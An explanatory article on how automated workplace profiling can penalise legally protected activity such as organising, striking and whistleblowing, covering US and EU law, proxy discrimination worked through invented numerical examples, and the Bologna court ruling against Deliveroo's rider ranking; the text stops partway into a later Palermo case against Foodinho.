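# Automated profiling and the suppression of legally protected dissent

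## What is automated profiling, and which kinds of dissent does the law protect?

Automated profiling is the use of software to evaluate a person, or to predict something about them, from personal data. Banks profile borrowers, insurers profile drivers, employers profile workers, and governments profile the people they govern. The result is often a risk score, a number or rank that others use to decide how to treat the person. Lawful conduct can raise this score. Some of that conduct is protected activity, which means the law forbids punishing people for it. Examples include organising a union, striking, reporting wrongdoing and criticising the government. A profiling system can penalise these acts because someone built it to find them, or because they leave data that resembles signs of theft, idleness or disloyalty.

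"Dissent" is a loose term for the activities the law protects. US labour law protects a conversation in which two cashiers compare their pay slips, just as it protects a strike, even though the cashiers may not think they are dissenting.

*Who's Got the Power?* (2026), written by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji for two US advocacy groups, reports that more than two-thirds of US workers are subject to at least one form of electronic monitoring, a figure taken from research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. The figure covers monitoring, which supplies the data for profiling, but it doesn't show how many workers are scored, since some of what is collected, such as camera footage, may never be analysed.

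### From a record to a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives a usable definition of profiling. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, break the definition into three elements: the processing is at least partly automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability, behaviour or movements. Borderline cases depend on the aim. A shop that sorts its customers by age to get a general picture of its trade is not profiling them. A fine based purely on a speed camera is an automated decision without profiling, but if the amount depends on the driver's habits over several months, the decision also involves profiling.

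In an invented example, a warehouse worker's handheld scanner registers nothing between 2:10 and 2:21 p.m. because she is in the next aisle, comparing pay with a colleague. The scanner stores a time, a device and a staff number, but nothing about the conversation. Under the guidelines, this would count as observed data, as distinct from data that people provide themselves, such as answers to a questionnaire, or data that someone infers about them.

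The employer's software then matches the staff number against door-badge records, the shift rota, the internal chat system and the file of complaints. This is data fusion, the joining of records about one person from separate sources into a single profile. Frerick and colleagues list cameras, sensors, wearable devices and keystroke loggers among the workplace sources, and note that employers also buy information for purposes such as background checks from data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal data. Joining records is itself a regulated act under the GDPR, whose opening chapter, *CHAPTER I General provisions*, includes "alignment or combination" among the operations that count as processing. Joining can also make a record more revealing. An eleven-minute gap means very little alone, but combined with location data it shows who was standing next to whom.

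The next step is inference. Suppose the company wants to predict theft of stock. Its software compares employees dismissed for stealing with everyone else and finds that the dismissed employees left their assigned aisles more often. Leaving the aisle becomes a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded one because the two tend to occur together. The guidelines describe this kind of profiling as inferring something about an individual from the qualities of others who appear statistically similar, and note that it creates "new" personal data that the person never supplied. The company now attributes to the worker an elevated theft risk that she doesn't know about and could not have disclosed.

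The software combines the aisle data with her idle minutes and a few other measures and gives her 81 out of 100. Idle minutes are a neutral metric, a measure that does not mention protected activity but may still penalise it. No part of the formula refers to pay talk or unions. A week later her supervisor has to cut some shifts, opens a list of staff sorted by score, and starts from the top. This decision is based on profiling, but because a person made it, it may fall outside the GDPR's special rules for decisions made solely by machine.

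How much the supervisor should trust a score of 81 depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait the system is looking for. Say the warehouse employs 1,000 people and 20 of them steal. A system that catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest staff will flag 18 thieves and 49 honest people, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. If there are only two thieves, the same system will flag about two thieves and 50 honest people. The honest people it flags are those whose recorded behaviour most resembles that of past thieves. In this warehouse, that means people who often leave their aisles, as someone trying to organise colleagues has to do.

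### Which acts the law protects, and against whom

Labour law protects the widest range of everyday conduct. The *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935, the main US labour statute, gives employees the right to form and join unions, to bargain collectively, and to engage in "other concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection. Concerted activity means workers acting together over pay or conditions, with or without a union. Talk alone qualifies, so employers may not punish, interrogate or surveil employees for discussing their wages with each other, according to *Your Rights to Discuss Wages* by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act. Signing a union card, which states that the worker wants a union to represent her, falls under the right to join or assist a union. The NLRB's *Your Rights* also lists strikes among the protected concerted activities.

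According to the NLRB's *Employee Rights*, the law also protects a lone employee who brings a group complaint to management, acts on colleagues' authority or tries to start group action. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* lists other protected activities, including petitions, joint refusals to work in unsafe conditions, and going together to a government agency or the press. It also states that workers can lose protection by saying something egregiously offensive or knowingly and maliciously false, or by disparaging the employer's products without connecting the complaint to any labour dispute.

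These duties apply to private employers. The Act's definition of an employer includes "any person acting as an agent of an employer, directly or indirectly", so an outside firm that scores staff on an employer's behalf may count as one. The definition excludes government bodies, and also railways and airlines, which have their own statute. The Act does not cover independent contractors, supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers in private homes, or anyone employed by a parent or spouse. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to assign, discipline or direct other employees, whatever their title. The man with the sorted list in the warehouse is probably a supervisor, and if he had joined the conversation about pay, the Act would not have protected him. It might protect him if he refused to use the list against organisers, since the Board says that supervisors penalised for refusing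 to break the Act may be protected.

The exclusion of contractors matters a good deal for profiling because ride-hail companies treat their drivers as contractors and manage them largely through software. State law fills some of the gaps. CLJE's *Building Worker Power in Cities & States* (2024), a guide from a labour-law centre at Harvard, reports that 14 states give farm workers collective bargaining rights. Massachusetts gave ride-hail drivers these rights in 2024, and California did so in 2025. Federal law blocks states from doing the same for supervisors. Public employees' rights vary by state, and 33 states forbid them to strike.

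Whistleblower law covers reports of wrongdoing, such as an aircraft mechanic telling the aviation regulator that her company skips inspections. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces more than 20, each for its own field, such as aviation, nuclear power, food safety or securities. In general, they protect reports to the employer as well as to an authority, and they protect a worker who was mistaken if she reasonably and in good faith believed there was a violation. OSHA's list of forbidden retaliation includes cutting hours, denying promotion, refusing to hire and blacklisting, and a score could easily inform any of these decisions. The statutes mainly bind employers in the industries they name, and the general workplace-safety law doesn't cover public employees other than postal workers. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower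 Protection*, federal employees who face retaliation for disclosing lawbreaking or gross waste can complain to a separate body, the Office of Special Counsel.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects a much wider range of people. It covers workers in the private and public sectors, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of their connection to the reporter. Its subject matter is narrower, since the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the fields the directive lists, though member states may extend protection further.

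Political speech works differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* (2022), it generally does not restrict private parties, with narrow exceptions, such as when official pressure is so heavy that the private party no longer makes an independent decision. A city may not punish residents for marching against its police department, but state law determines whether a private employer may fire them for it. One employment lawyer quoted in Bussewitz and Grantham-Philips (2025), *After Charlie Kirk’s assassination*, describes "pockets of protection" around the country. Another gives the example of New York, where an employer cannot fire someone for joining a weekend political protest in which they did not associate themselves with the company. Much of the United States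 has no such rule.

Legal protection for dissent depends heavily on who punishes it, as the aftermath of the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 shows. GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 600 people who were fired, suspended or investigated over what they had said about his death. Every resolved case known by June 2026 involved a government body or a public institution. This does not mean private employers were more lenient, because their staff mostly had no constitutional claim to bring. The posts reached the authorities through complaints and online campaigns, not scoring software, but a public employer that relied on a score would face the same constitutional limits.

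A single post can fall under several of these laws or none. Suppose a nurse writes online that her ward is dangerously short of staff. If she works for a private hospital and speaks for her colleagues, the post may be concerted activity; the NLRB's published cases include a paramedic who lost a job over work grievances posted on Facebook. If the hospital is public, the question falls under the First Amendment instead. If she complains to a safety regulator about the ward, whistleblower law may apply. Software that picks up the post has its words and date, but it will seldom have the facts that decide whether punishing her is lawful, such as whether she was speaking for others and what she reasonably believed.

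### Three routes to suppression

Profiling can suppress protected activity by deliberate targeting, by an unintended penalty, or by self-censorship, and each calls for different evidence.

Deliberate targeting is the use of profiling to find people who organise, report or protest. Frerick and colleagues call the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organisers "algorithmic unionbusting". A system may score each worker on how likely she is to support a union, which lets the employer act before she has done anything. Employers can also target organisers with software that makes no reference to unions. If it records everyone's small infractions, the employer can discipline organisers for theirs and overlook the rest. Proof of deliberate targeting usually comes from documents such as specifications and emails, or from a pattern of selective discipline.

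An algorithm can penalise protected activity even if nobody intends it to. Frerick and colleagues ask readers to imagine a scheduling or productivity algorithm that happens to penalise the informal conversations and overlapping shifts through which workers organise. Courts have dealt with the problem in practice, notably in an Italian ruling on a reliability score at the delivery company Deliveroo that treated strikers as absentees. In such cases there may be no incriminating email, so the evidence has to come from comparing the scores of people who took part in the protected activity with those of similar people who did not.

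Self-censorship, or the chilling effect, happens when people give up lawful speech or association because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them. The system does not have to be accurate, or even exist, as long as people believe in it. If the warehouse worker thinks that management studies every gap in her scanning, she skips the conversation and no gap appears in the log. A secret system that nobody suspects can penalise many people without chilling any of them. Frerick and colleagues argue that constant monitoring discourages workers from talking beyond what the job requires, and so erodes the trust that organising depends on. This is plausible, but they support it more with argument than with measurement. The effect is hard to measure because the lost speech never took place, so researchers have to compare how people behave with and without the belief that someone is watching.

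One system can work by all three routes, at once or in turn. A manager may introduce an idle-time rule only to raise output, discover a year later that it mostly penalises the union's supporters, and keep it for that reason. The penalty was accidental at first and is now deliberate targeting, though the code hasn't changed. Some staff will also stop talking to the organisers once they notice who is losing shifts.

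## How can a score penalise protected activity it was never told about?

An employer that wants to keep union activity out of a score will usually start by deleting the column that records union membership, but union activity also affects other data. A warehouse worker who is organising messages people on other teams because she needs their support. A nurse who thinks her ward is unsafe phones the complaint line. Strikers are all absent on the same day. These messages, calls and absences aren't recorded as protected activity, but they result from it, so the activity will still affect any score that uses those records.

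Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. The data hold the same fact in more than one place, so deleting one copy does not remove the fact. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among discriminatory practices, alongside redlining, in which lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The usual example is a postcode that reveals a borrower's ethnic origin. Sometimes only certain values of a field are revealing, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes, citing the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst. For instance, most numbers in an office phone log reveal nothing, but one may belong to the union. Fields that look harmless separately can also be revealing together, as in a browsing history, which is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls removing protected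 attributes ineffective.

In 2022, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target users by health, race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) points out that without a "Gay Pride" category, algorithms may still find gay users through other things those users click on.

### Three weak signals

Take an invented company with 1,000 workers, 100 of whom are organising. Its data contain three signals: frequent messages to other teams, a call to the complaint line, and an absence on one particular day. Each signal appears with probability 0.6 for an organiser and 0.2 for anyone else. Assume also that the signals are independent within each group, so that an organiser who has phoned the complaint line is no more likely than other organisers to have been absent. On average, the numbers come out like this:

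| Who gets flagged | Organisers | Others | Organisers' share of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with one given signal | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Everyone with any two or more | 64.8 | 93.6 | 41% |
| Everyone with all three | 21.6 | 7.2 | 75% |

A single signal is poor evidence that someone is an organiser, since three out of four people who show it are not. Among people who show all three signals, three out of four are organisers, but requiring all three finds only 22 of the 100 organisers.

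Now suppose that nobody at the company is looking for organisers. The score is meant to predict resignations, it gives one point for each signal, and managers review everyone with two points or more. They will review 65 per cent of the organisers and 10 per cent of everyone else. Most of the people they review (94 of 158) have nothing to do with the union, so the list may look unremarkable to the managers who use it, but an organiser is still about six times as likely as another employee to be on it.

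Odds give the same result faster. Before any evidence, the odds that a worker is an organiser are 100 to 900, or 1:9. A signal that is three times as common among organisers (0.6 against 0.2) multiplies those odds by 3, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. One signal makes the odds 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. Three signals multiply the original odds by 27, giving 27:9, or 75 per cent. A missing signal halves the odds, because 40 per cent of organisers lack it against 80 per cent of others. Someone with exactly two signals therefore has odds of 4.5:9, or a one in three chance of being an organiser. The 41 per cent in the table averages these people with the smaller number who show all three.

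Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses the same rule to decide when a field in a loan application reveals a borrower's demographic group, and shows why a fixed percentage works badly for small groups. If a reviewer objects to a field only once it makes membership 95 per cent certain, the field needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to trigger an objection for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 for one that makes up 3 per cent. For the organisers in the example, at 10 per cent, the figure would be 171, so even the three signals together, with their ratio of 27, would not trigger an objection. Sharma proposes using the same ratio for every group instead. However, that test examines one field at a time, and each field in the example would show a ratio of only 3.

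Real signals are seldom independent, which reduces the gain from combining them. Someone in technical support messages every team and may also phone the complaint line as part of the job, so her second signal largely repeats the first. Suppose that among people who already show the first signal, 80 per cent of organisers and 60 per cent of others show the second. The second signal then multiplies the odds by 1.33 rather than 3, and a worker with both is an organiser 31 per cent of the time instead of 50. If three columns all record the same event, the share stays at 25 per cent. Software that still multiplies the odds by 3 for each column will report 75 per cent, so correlated signals can produce a very high score that is only weak evidence of organising. However, an employer that joins up its records has far more than three columns to use.

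### Why a score gives weight to such signals

The example assumed that the score awards points for these signals. A model can learn to do this from its labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases on which it is trained. Suppose managers marked 5 per cent of ordinary workers as a "poor fit" because of their work, and 20 per cent of organisers because they disliked the organising. Three-quarters of the people with all three signals are organisers, so about 16 per cent of that group carry the label. Among people with no signals, about 5 per cent do. A model trained on this history will rate the first group about three times as risky as the second, although the signals are unrelated to how well anyone works. Checking its predictions against the company's files won't expose the problem, because the same managers filled in the files. A record of dismissals has the same defect if some dismissals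 were retaliation.

Something like this may have happened at Amazon, which abandoned a recruitment tool that favoured men by picking up proxies for sex on applicants' CVs. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, think it likely that men had done better at the company because its culture favoured them. If so, the tool correctly predicted success that was itself the product of bias.

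Accurate labels can do similar damage when protected acts predict the target, meaning the outcome the employer wants to forecast. Common targets include staff turnover, productivity and performance, and *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation* (2024) describes predicting them as a growing area of research. People who are unhappy with their pay may organise, look for another job, or do both, so in some firms the signs of organising will predict resignations. In others, the most committed campaigners may be the last to leave. If the target is "disruption", an accurate forecast is partly a forecast of strikes, almost by definition, because strikers intend to disrupt the business.

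Anomaly detection needs no labelled examples of the behaviour it flags. It compares a person's recorded behaviour with their own past behaviour, or with that of people in similar jobs, and flags large differences. Insider-risk systems, which score staff on how likely they are to harm their organisation, can work this way. If stock clerks message an average of four people outside their team each week, with a standard deviation of three, a clerk who messages sixteen is four standard deviations above the average. Organising stands out because few people do it and they tend to do it in bursts. The people who start a campaign are the most exposed, because five workers behaving this way stand out among a thousand, while six hundred would change what counts as normal.

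Scores can also spread through records of contact. Suppose an organiser with a high risk score messages 30 colleagues and 25 of them turn her down. If the software adds risk for every contact with a high-scoring person, all 30 colleagues' scores go up, because the log records who contacted whom but not how they replied. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that passed people's phone data to a language model and asked for sensitive inferences. Some of the model's guesses similarly relied on a user's contacts or neighbours. It inferred that one user was likely a Democrat partly from how the neighbourhood voted, and that another was probably a member of the Mormon church because a term the church uses appeared among the organisation names in the phone's contacts.

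The last mechanism is feedback. Suppose two workers each break some minor rule ten times a year. A supervisor normally notices one breach in ten, but watches the worker with the higher score closely enough to notice half. The files then show five breaches for that worker and one for the other. When the company retrains the model on those files, the original score appears to have been right, even if it arose by chance.

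Feedback can also carry a penalty from one institution to another. Prince and Schwarcz describe how a hiring algorithm that rejects people leaves them without steady work, which harms their credit, and poor credit then makes insurance and health care harder to get. Each decision looks reasonable given the one before. A dismissed organiser could face the same sequence, starting when the next employer's software detects the gap in her employment record.

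### The theory of proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group as proxy discrimination only if that disparity is part of why the practice is useful to the firm. The firm does not have to intend to discriminate.

Their main example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to come from families with those cancers, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. Its Black customers may also pay more as a result, but this racial effect is accidental because their race is not what makes membership predictive. A statistical check can separate the two cases. Group membership would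 probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added each customer's genetic risk to the model, but would predict them as well as before if it added race instead.

The theory deals with traits such as race, sex, disability and genetic make-up, but it extends fairly easily to protected activity. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three ways in which a forbidden trait can come to predict a lawful target, and each has a workplace counterpart. In the causal case, the trait itself produces the outcome, as striking produces disruption. In the opaque case, the trait predicts the outcome through a factor that nobody can measure or has data on. For example, union supporters might resign more often because they have lost faith in a manager, which no dataset records. In the indirect case, the factor is measurable but missing from the model. If organisers leave more often only because they work in the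 lowest pay grade, adding pay to the data removes the need for a proxy.

More data therefore helps in the indirect case but makes the other two worse, because it gives the model more material from which to build a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law bars the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data can capture its predictive power more directly. In their view, banning the obvious proxies does not solve the problem. The US law against genetic discrimination bars employers from using family medical history as well as test results, but a model could still use membership of a genetics page on social media. Similarly, if an employer stopped using messages between teams, its model might rely on shift swaps or lunch breaks instead.

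"Inevitable" is probably too strong for the workplace, where a small employer may hold too few records for such a pattern to emerge. The definition also depends on why a feature is predictive, which Prince and Schwarcz concede is immensely difficult, if not impossible, to identify ahead of time. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares their account with several rivals and concludes that no single definition is correct. Tschantz distinguishes a feature's capacity to stand in for a trait from its actual use in a decision, and warns that so many features have some of this capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and challenge almost any of them. A correlation between message volume and organising is therefore not by itself evidence that organisers are disadvantaged.

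The definition is also rather narrow for labour law. A company that deducts points for every missed shift will penalise strikers, but it values attendance for reasons unrelated to strikes. Prince and Schwarcz would class this as ordinary disparate impact, where a neutral rule happens to hit one group harder, although strikers lose the same number of points however the rule is classified.

### How much behaviour gives away

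Published research on inferring union support from behaviour is scarce. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026) models union membership in the United States, but it is designed to estimate rates for areas smaller than a state, and the predictors it considers include a worker's state and which of five broad sectors she works in. Information like this can give a rough initial estimate of how likely a worker is to belong to a union, but it can't distinguish an organiser from the person at the next workstation.

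Researchers have studied political affiliation much more, but their results are more modest than the subject's reputation suggests. Stobaugh and Murthy (2023), in *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, collected the public transactions of 218 Republicans and 218 Democrats on Venmo, a US payment app on which users attach a short note to each payment. Their model was correct 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, well below the 3 in the invented example, and it would take about six independent signals of this strength to match the three invented ones. Earlier studies of tweets and blog posts report accuracies between 68 and 94 per cent, but Stobaugh and Murthy cite work by Cohen and Ruths showing that the methods used on Twitter did nearly 30 per cent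 worse on ordinary users than on people who post about politics a lot. Records of who paid whom may be more revealing than the notes. Stobaugh and Murthy mention a browser extension that used Venmo payments to identify members of private organisations and people who had attended private events.

Combining weak signals does improve prediction in real data. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.22 between an algorithm's predictions from expressionless faces and people's scores on a political scale, after removing the influence of age, gender and ethnicity. Including those three characteristics raised the correlation to 0.31. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 5 to about 10 per cent, leaving about 90 per cent unexplained.

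The phone study by Radway and colleagues had richer data, including contacts, calendars, photos and location. Its 465 participants rated 49 per cent of the inferences about them as accurate and another 17 per cent as somewhat accurate. Only 2.4 per cent of the inferences concerned politics, so the overall ratings are a poor guide to how accurate the political ones were. Language models can also infer political alignment from ordinary online conversation, according to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026).

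None of these accuracies would justify treating an individual as a known union supporter, but a score can do harm without identifying anyone. In the invented company, the points system put two-thirds of the organisers under review, even though most of the people it flagged were not organisers.

### Is a predictive feature a legitimate one?

An employer can reply that a feature which predicts theft or resignations is legitimate, no matter whom it flags. This argument has some merit, since an employer losing warehouse stock does have a reason to care who keeps leaving their aisle. Barocas and Selbst accept that criteria which are "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also act as proxies, and that withholding them often means losing information that demonstrably bears on the decision. Sharma gives the example of credit scores, which differ between demographic groups but are generally treated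 as acceptable by lenders.

Showing that a feature predicts "poor fit" does not justify penalising workers for it if the "poor fit" labels in the training data record past retaliation. The feature then predicts how managers used to treat organisers, and an employer can hardly defend a penalty by pointing out that it has imposed the same one before.

When the labels are accurate, the answer depends on the law's purpose. Prince and Schwarcz point out that some laws forbid even rational discrimination. Many US states, for example, bar insurers from discriminating against victims of domestic violence, even though these victims face a higher risk of injury and death. Such laws exist to prevent an outcome, so sound statistics don't excuse a firm that produces it. The right to strike fits this pattern. Strikes work by costing employers money, and the right would be worth little if employers could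 get rid of everyone whose data suggested they might strike.

Prince and Schwarcz add that such penalties deter useful behaviour. Before Congress banned genetic discrimination, some people avoided genetic tests because they feared what employers or insurers would do with the results. Proxies can also let a conversation about pay affect a theft score. Sloan and Warner (2019), in *The Proxy Problem*, raise a broader concern about the fairness of proxies, which let one area of a person's life have consequences in another that seems unconnected.

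Courts may still accept the employer's argument. Under US disparate impact rules, a firm can defend a neutral practice by showing that it is a business necessity. Prince and Schwarcz expect that a proxy that improves a forecast will usually meet that standard.

The hardest cases involve features that can indicate two things at once, as leaving the aisle may indicate both theft and organising. The company could apply the check from the insurance example by looking only at workers who are not organising and seeing whether those who often leave their aisles steal more than the rest. If they do, the link with theft is genuine, though the score will still penalise organisers. But the check requires a list of who is organising, which a hostile manager could use against them.

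Employers can also modify a feature instead of keeping it whole or dropping it. Sharma imagines a lender that uses the length of a borrower's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping the figure would hide the ages of older borrowers and keep part of the predictive value. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, reports that an automated method along these lines predicted better than deleting the feature, on both artificial and public data. Similarly, an attendance score could count individual absences but leave out days when many people stayed away together. This would protect most strikers with little loss of accuracy, but not an organiser whose activity can be inferred from a dozen other columns.

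## What happened when a delivery platform's reliability score treated strikers as absentees?

Until November 2020, the food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders partly by attendance and made no allowance for strikes. Three Bologna unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, sued over the ranking in December 2019. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), the city's court of first instance, found that the ranking discriminated against riders who strike. In *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, the labour-law scholar Purificato (2021) calls the ruling unprecedented in Europe.

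### How the ranking worked

Riders signed on as self-employed and could either book sessions in advance or log in on the spot if a zone still had room. Every Monday Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar in three stages. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. Later groups chose from the sessions that were left.

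Deliveroo's rider statistics consisted of two indices, reliability and participation. Reliability fell whenever a rider did not log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked session. Participation measured how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, the busiest hours for home delivery. To log in, riders had to be inside the delivery zone, which the app checked using their phone's location. Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated the statistics. According to Deliveroo, "Frank", the name commentators often use for the ranking system, was a separate algorithm that assigned orders.

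Antonio Prisco, a rider and union activist from Naples, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third, where he sometimes found none. These are one man's estimates, and he was the unions' witness, but Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that riders in the first group had more sessions to choose from.

The two sides disagreed about late cancellation. Deliveroo maintained that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their statistics. But according to its website, if a rider cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, that day would count among the 14 working days used for the calculation, and the statistics might fall. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. Madelli first denied any effect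 on reliability, then conceded that a late cancellation could lower participation. The judge concluded that cancelling late could harm a rider's ranking.

A rider who had booked a Saturday evening and then wanted to join a strike therefore had four options:

| What the rider does | Effect on the ranking | Effect on the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away without cancelling | Reliability falls, and participation may fall too | The session goes unworked |
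| Cancels less than 24 hours ahead | Participation may fall | Deliveroo has some time to find a replacement |
| Cancels earlier | None | Deliveroo can easily find a replacement |
| Logs in and refuses every order | None | The rider has to go to the delivery zone in order to strike |

Deliveroo cited the last option as proof that riders could stop work without penalty. But in the judge's view, strikers are entitled to stay away from work altogether. She also rejected early cancellation as a solution, because Italian courts allow strikes without notice and a strike does little economic damage if the company can replace the strikers in time.

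The published rules suggest two further effects, though nobody produced data on either at the trial. Because the groups were fixed shares of all riders, a strike that everyone joined would have left the rankings largely unchanged, but riders who struck while most of their colleagues worked would have fallen behind them. The penalty could also last longest for riders who had already lost work. If only days with booked sessions counted towards the 14, a missed session would affect the score of someone working five days a week for nearly three weeks, and that of someone who could find only one day a week for fourteen weeks.

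Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that when the unions proposed strikes, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. This is second-hand evidence from a party to the case, but the judge thought it supported her conclusion.

### Why anti-discrimination law applied

Deliveroo's contract described the riders as self-employed, which might have put them outside employment law. The judge did not need to settle their status, because a 2019 Italian law extends the anti-discrimination rules for employees to self-employed delivery riders and expressly includes access to the platform. Legislative Decree 216 of 2003, which implements an EU directive on equal treatment at work, also covers access to self-employment.

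That decree forbids discrimination on grounds of religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but doesn't mention unions. The judge followed a 2020 decision of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which held that "belief" includes trade-union belief. The Cassation judges reasoned that lawmakers would not have needed to add "belief" to "religion" if they had meant only convictions resembling a religion. Their decision protects taking part in union activity as well as union membership.

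Some Italian scholars reject this reading. Purificato defends it, partly by citing decisions of the European Court of Human Rights that link union freedom to freedom of thought, but notes that the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on the point. The argument fits union membership better than strikes, since a rider may strike over pay without holding any particular conviction. Purificato answers that striking is one of the main ways to exercise union freedom, so covering the conviction but not the strike would leave riders with little protection.

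Deliveroo also argued that the unions could not sue because they had not proved that any rider belonged to them. But the decree allows representative organisations to sue on their own account when discrimination is collective and the victims cannot be readily identified. The potential victims were all the riders who had joined a strike or might want to. The unions' statutes committed them to fighting discrimination at work, which was enough to let them sue.

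This route mattered because it was uncertain whether unions could sue on riders' behalf under the Workers' Statute, Italy's ordinary law against anti-union conduct. In February 2021, Purificato reports, a Florence judge refused to let unions use the statute against Deliveroo because of how the judge classified the riders. Courts in Palermo and Turin have since applied it to riders, according to NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a legal manual from the national union whose Bologna branch was one of the claimants.

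### Why ignoring the reason for an absence was discrimination

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Deliveroo's rule was neutral in that it counted every missed session the same. The company said it did not know why riders missed sessions and did not want to know, which it called "unawareness" and the unions called "blindness". The judge considered this the source of the discrimination, because Deliveroo treated a rider who skipped a session for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child.

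Deliveroo made only two exceptions. Madelli explained that if an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, staff could run a program that simulated attendance and so preserved the rider's statistics. The judge inferred that the company could consider why a rider was absent when it wanted to, and that it had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes.

This finding comes close to a finding of intent, and *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) raises the question of whether the case was one of direct discrimination. The unions had alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking just as riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018. The judge did not have to decide whether the strikes were the reason for it, because under Italian discrimination law a rule's effect matters regardless of the employer's intent.

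The rules on proof also helped the unions. Claimants need only show facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then rebut the presumption. To justify an indirectly discriminatory rule, the company has to prove that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo mainly argued that the riders were self-employed, which the judge thought too abstract to justify anything. It added that the system freed unwanted sessions for other riders. The judge objected that riders who missed a session could not excuse the absence by proving a reason the law recognises, though she saw nothing wrong with encouraging riders to cancel in good time.

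She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros, partly as a deterrent, and to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The riders received nothing because none of them was a party to the case.

### Deliveroo's replies

Deliveroo objected that nobody had shown an actual instance of discrimination, and that the booking system was no longer in use. The second point was true. Since 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, riders' statistics had no longer affected when they could book. A spokesperson quoted in VICE's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* called the system a "historic optional booking model". The judge accepted that she could no longer order Deliveroo to stop using it. However, the unions had also asked for a declaration and damages for the past, and Deliveroo still denied wrongdoing, so the case still needed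 a decision.

The first reply is also fair on the facts. No striker testified to moving down a group after a strike, and nobody counted the hours strikers lost. Prisco did describe a drop, but the order does not connect the sessions he cancelled with a strike. Fava, a commentator on the case, also calls the penalty potential.

The reply fails legally because the decree covers rules that *may* put a group at a disadvantage. The judge also cited the EU Court of Justice, which has held that direct discrimination does not require an identifiable victim. The potential effect was hardly speculative here, since Deliveroo had admitted that a missed session lowered reliability, and a rider who strikes by staying away misses the session. The trial did not establish the size of the harm, and the 50,000 euros is not an estimate of it.

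It is unclear whether the ruling survived an appeal. NIdiL CGIL's manual reports that the Bologna appeal court upheld it on 14 December 2023, but WageIndicator's *December 2023* (2023) describes that month's appeal ruling against Deliveroo as one about forcing riders to accept a collective agreement with another union, UGL. There may have been two rulings, but two details in the manual's account are odd. It says the appeal court confirmed an order to stop the conduct, although the 2020 decision contained no such order, and it gives a 2023 case number, which would better fit an appeal against a January 2023 judgment on the UGL agreement.

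### Later Italian decisions on rider scores

The clearest successor is a judgment of the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) against Foodinho, the delivery platform Glovo's Italian company. Foodinho gave riders an "excellence score" based on customer ratings, deliveries over the past 28 days, work at peak hours, and "no-shows" (booked sessions for which the rider did not check in). Riders with higher scores could book earlier. No-shows made up only 5 per cent of the score, and Foodinho, like Deliveroo, argued that strikers could check in and refuse orders.

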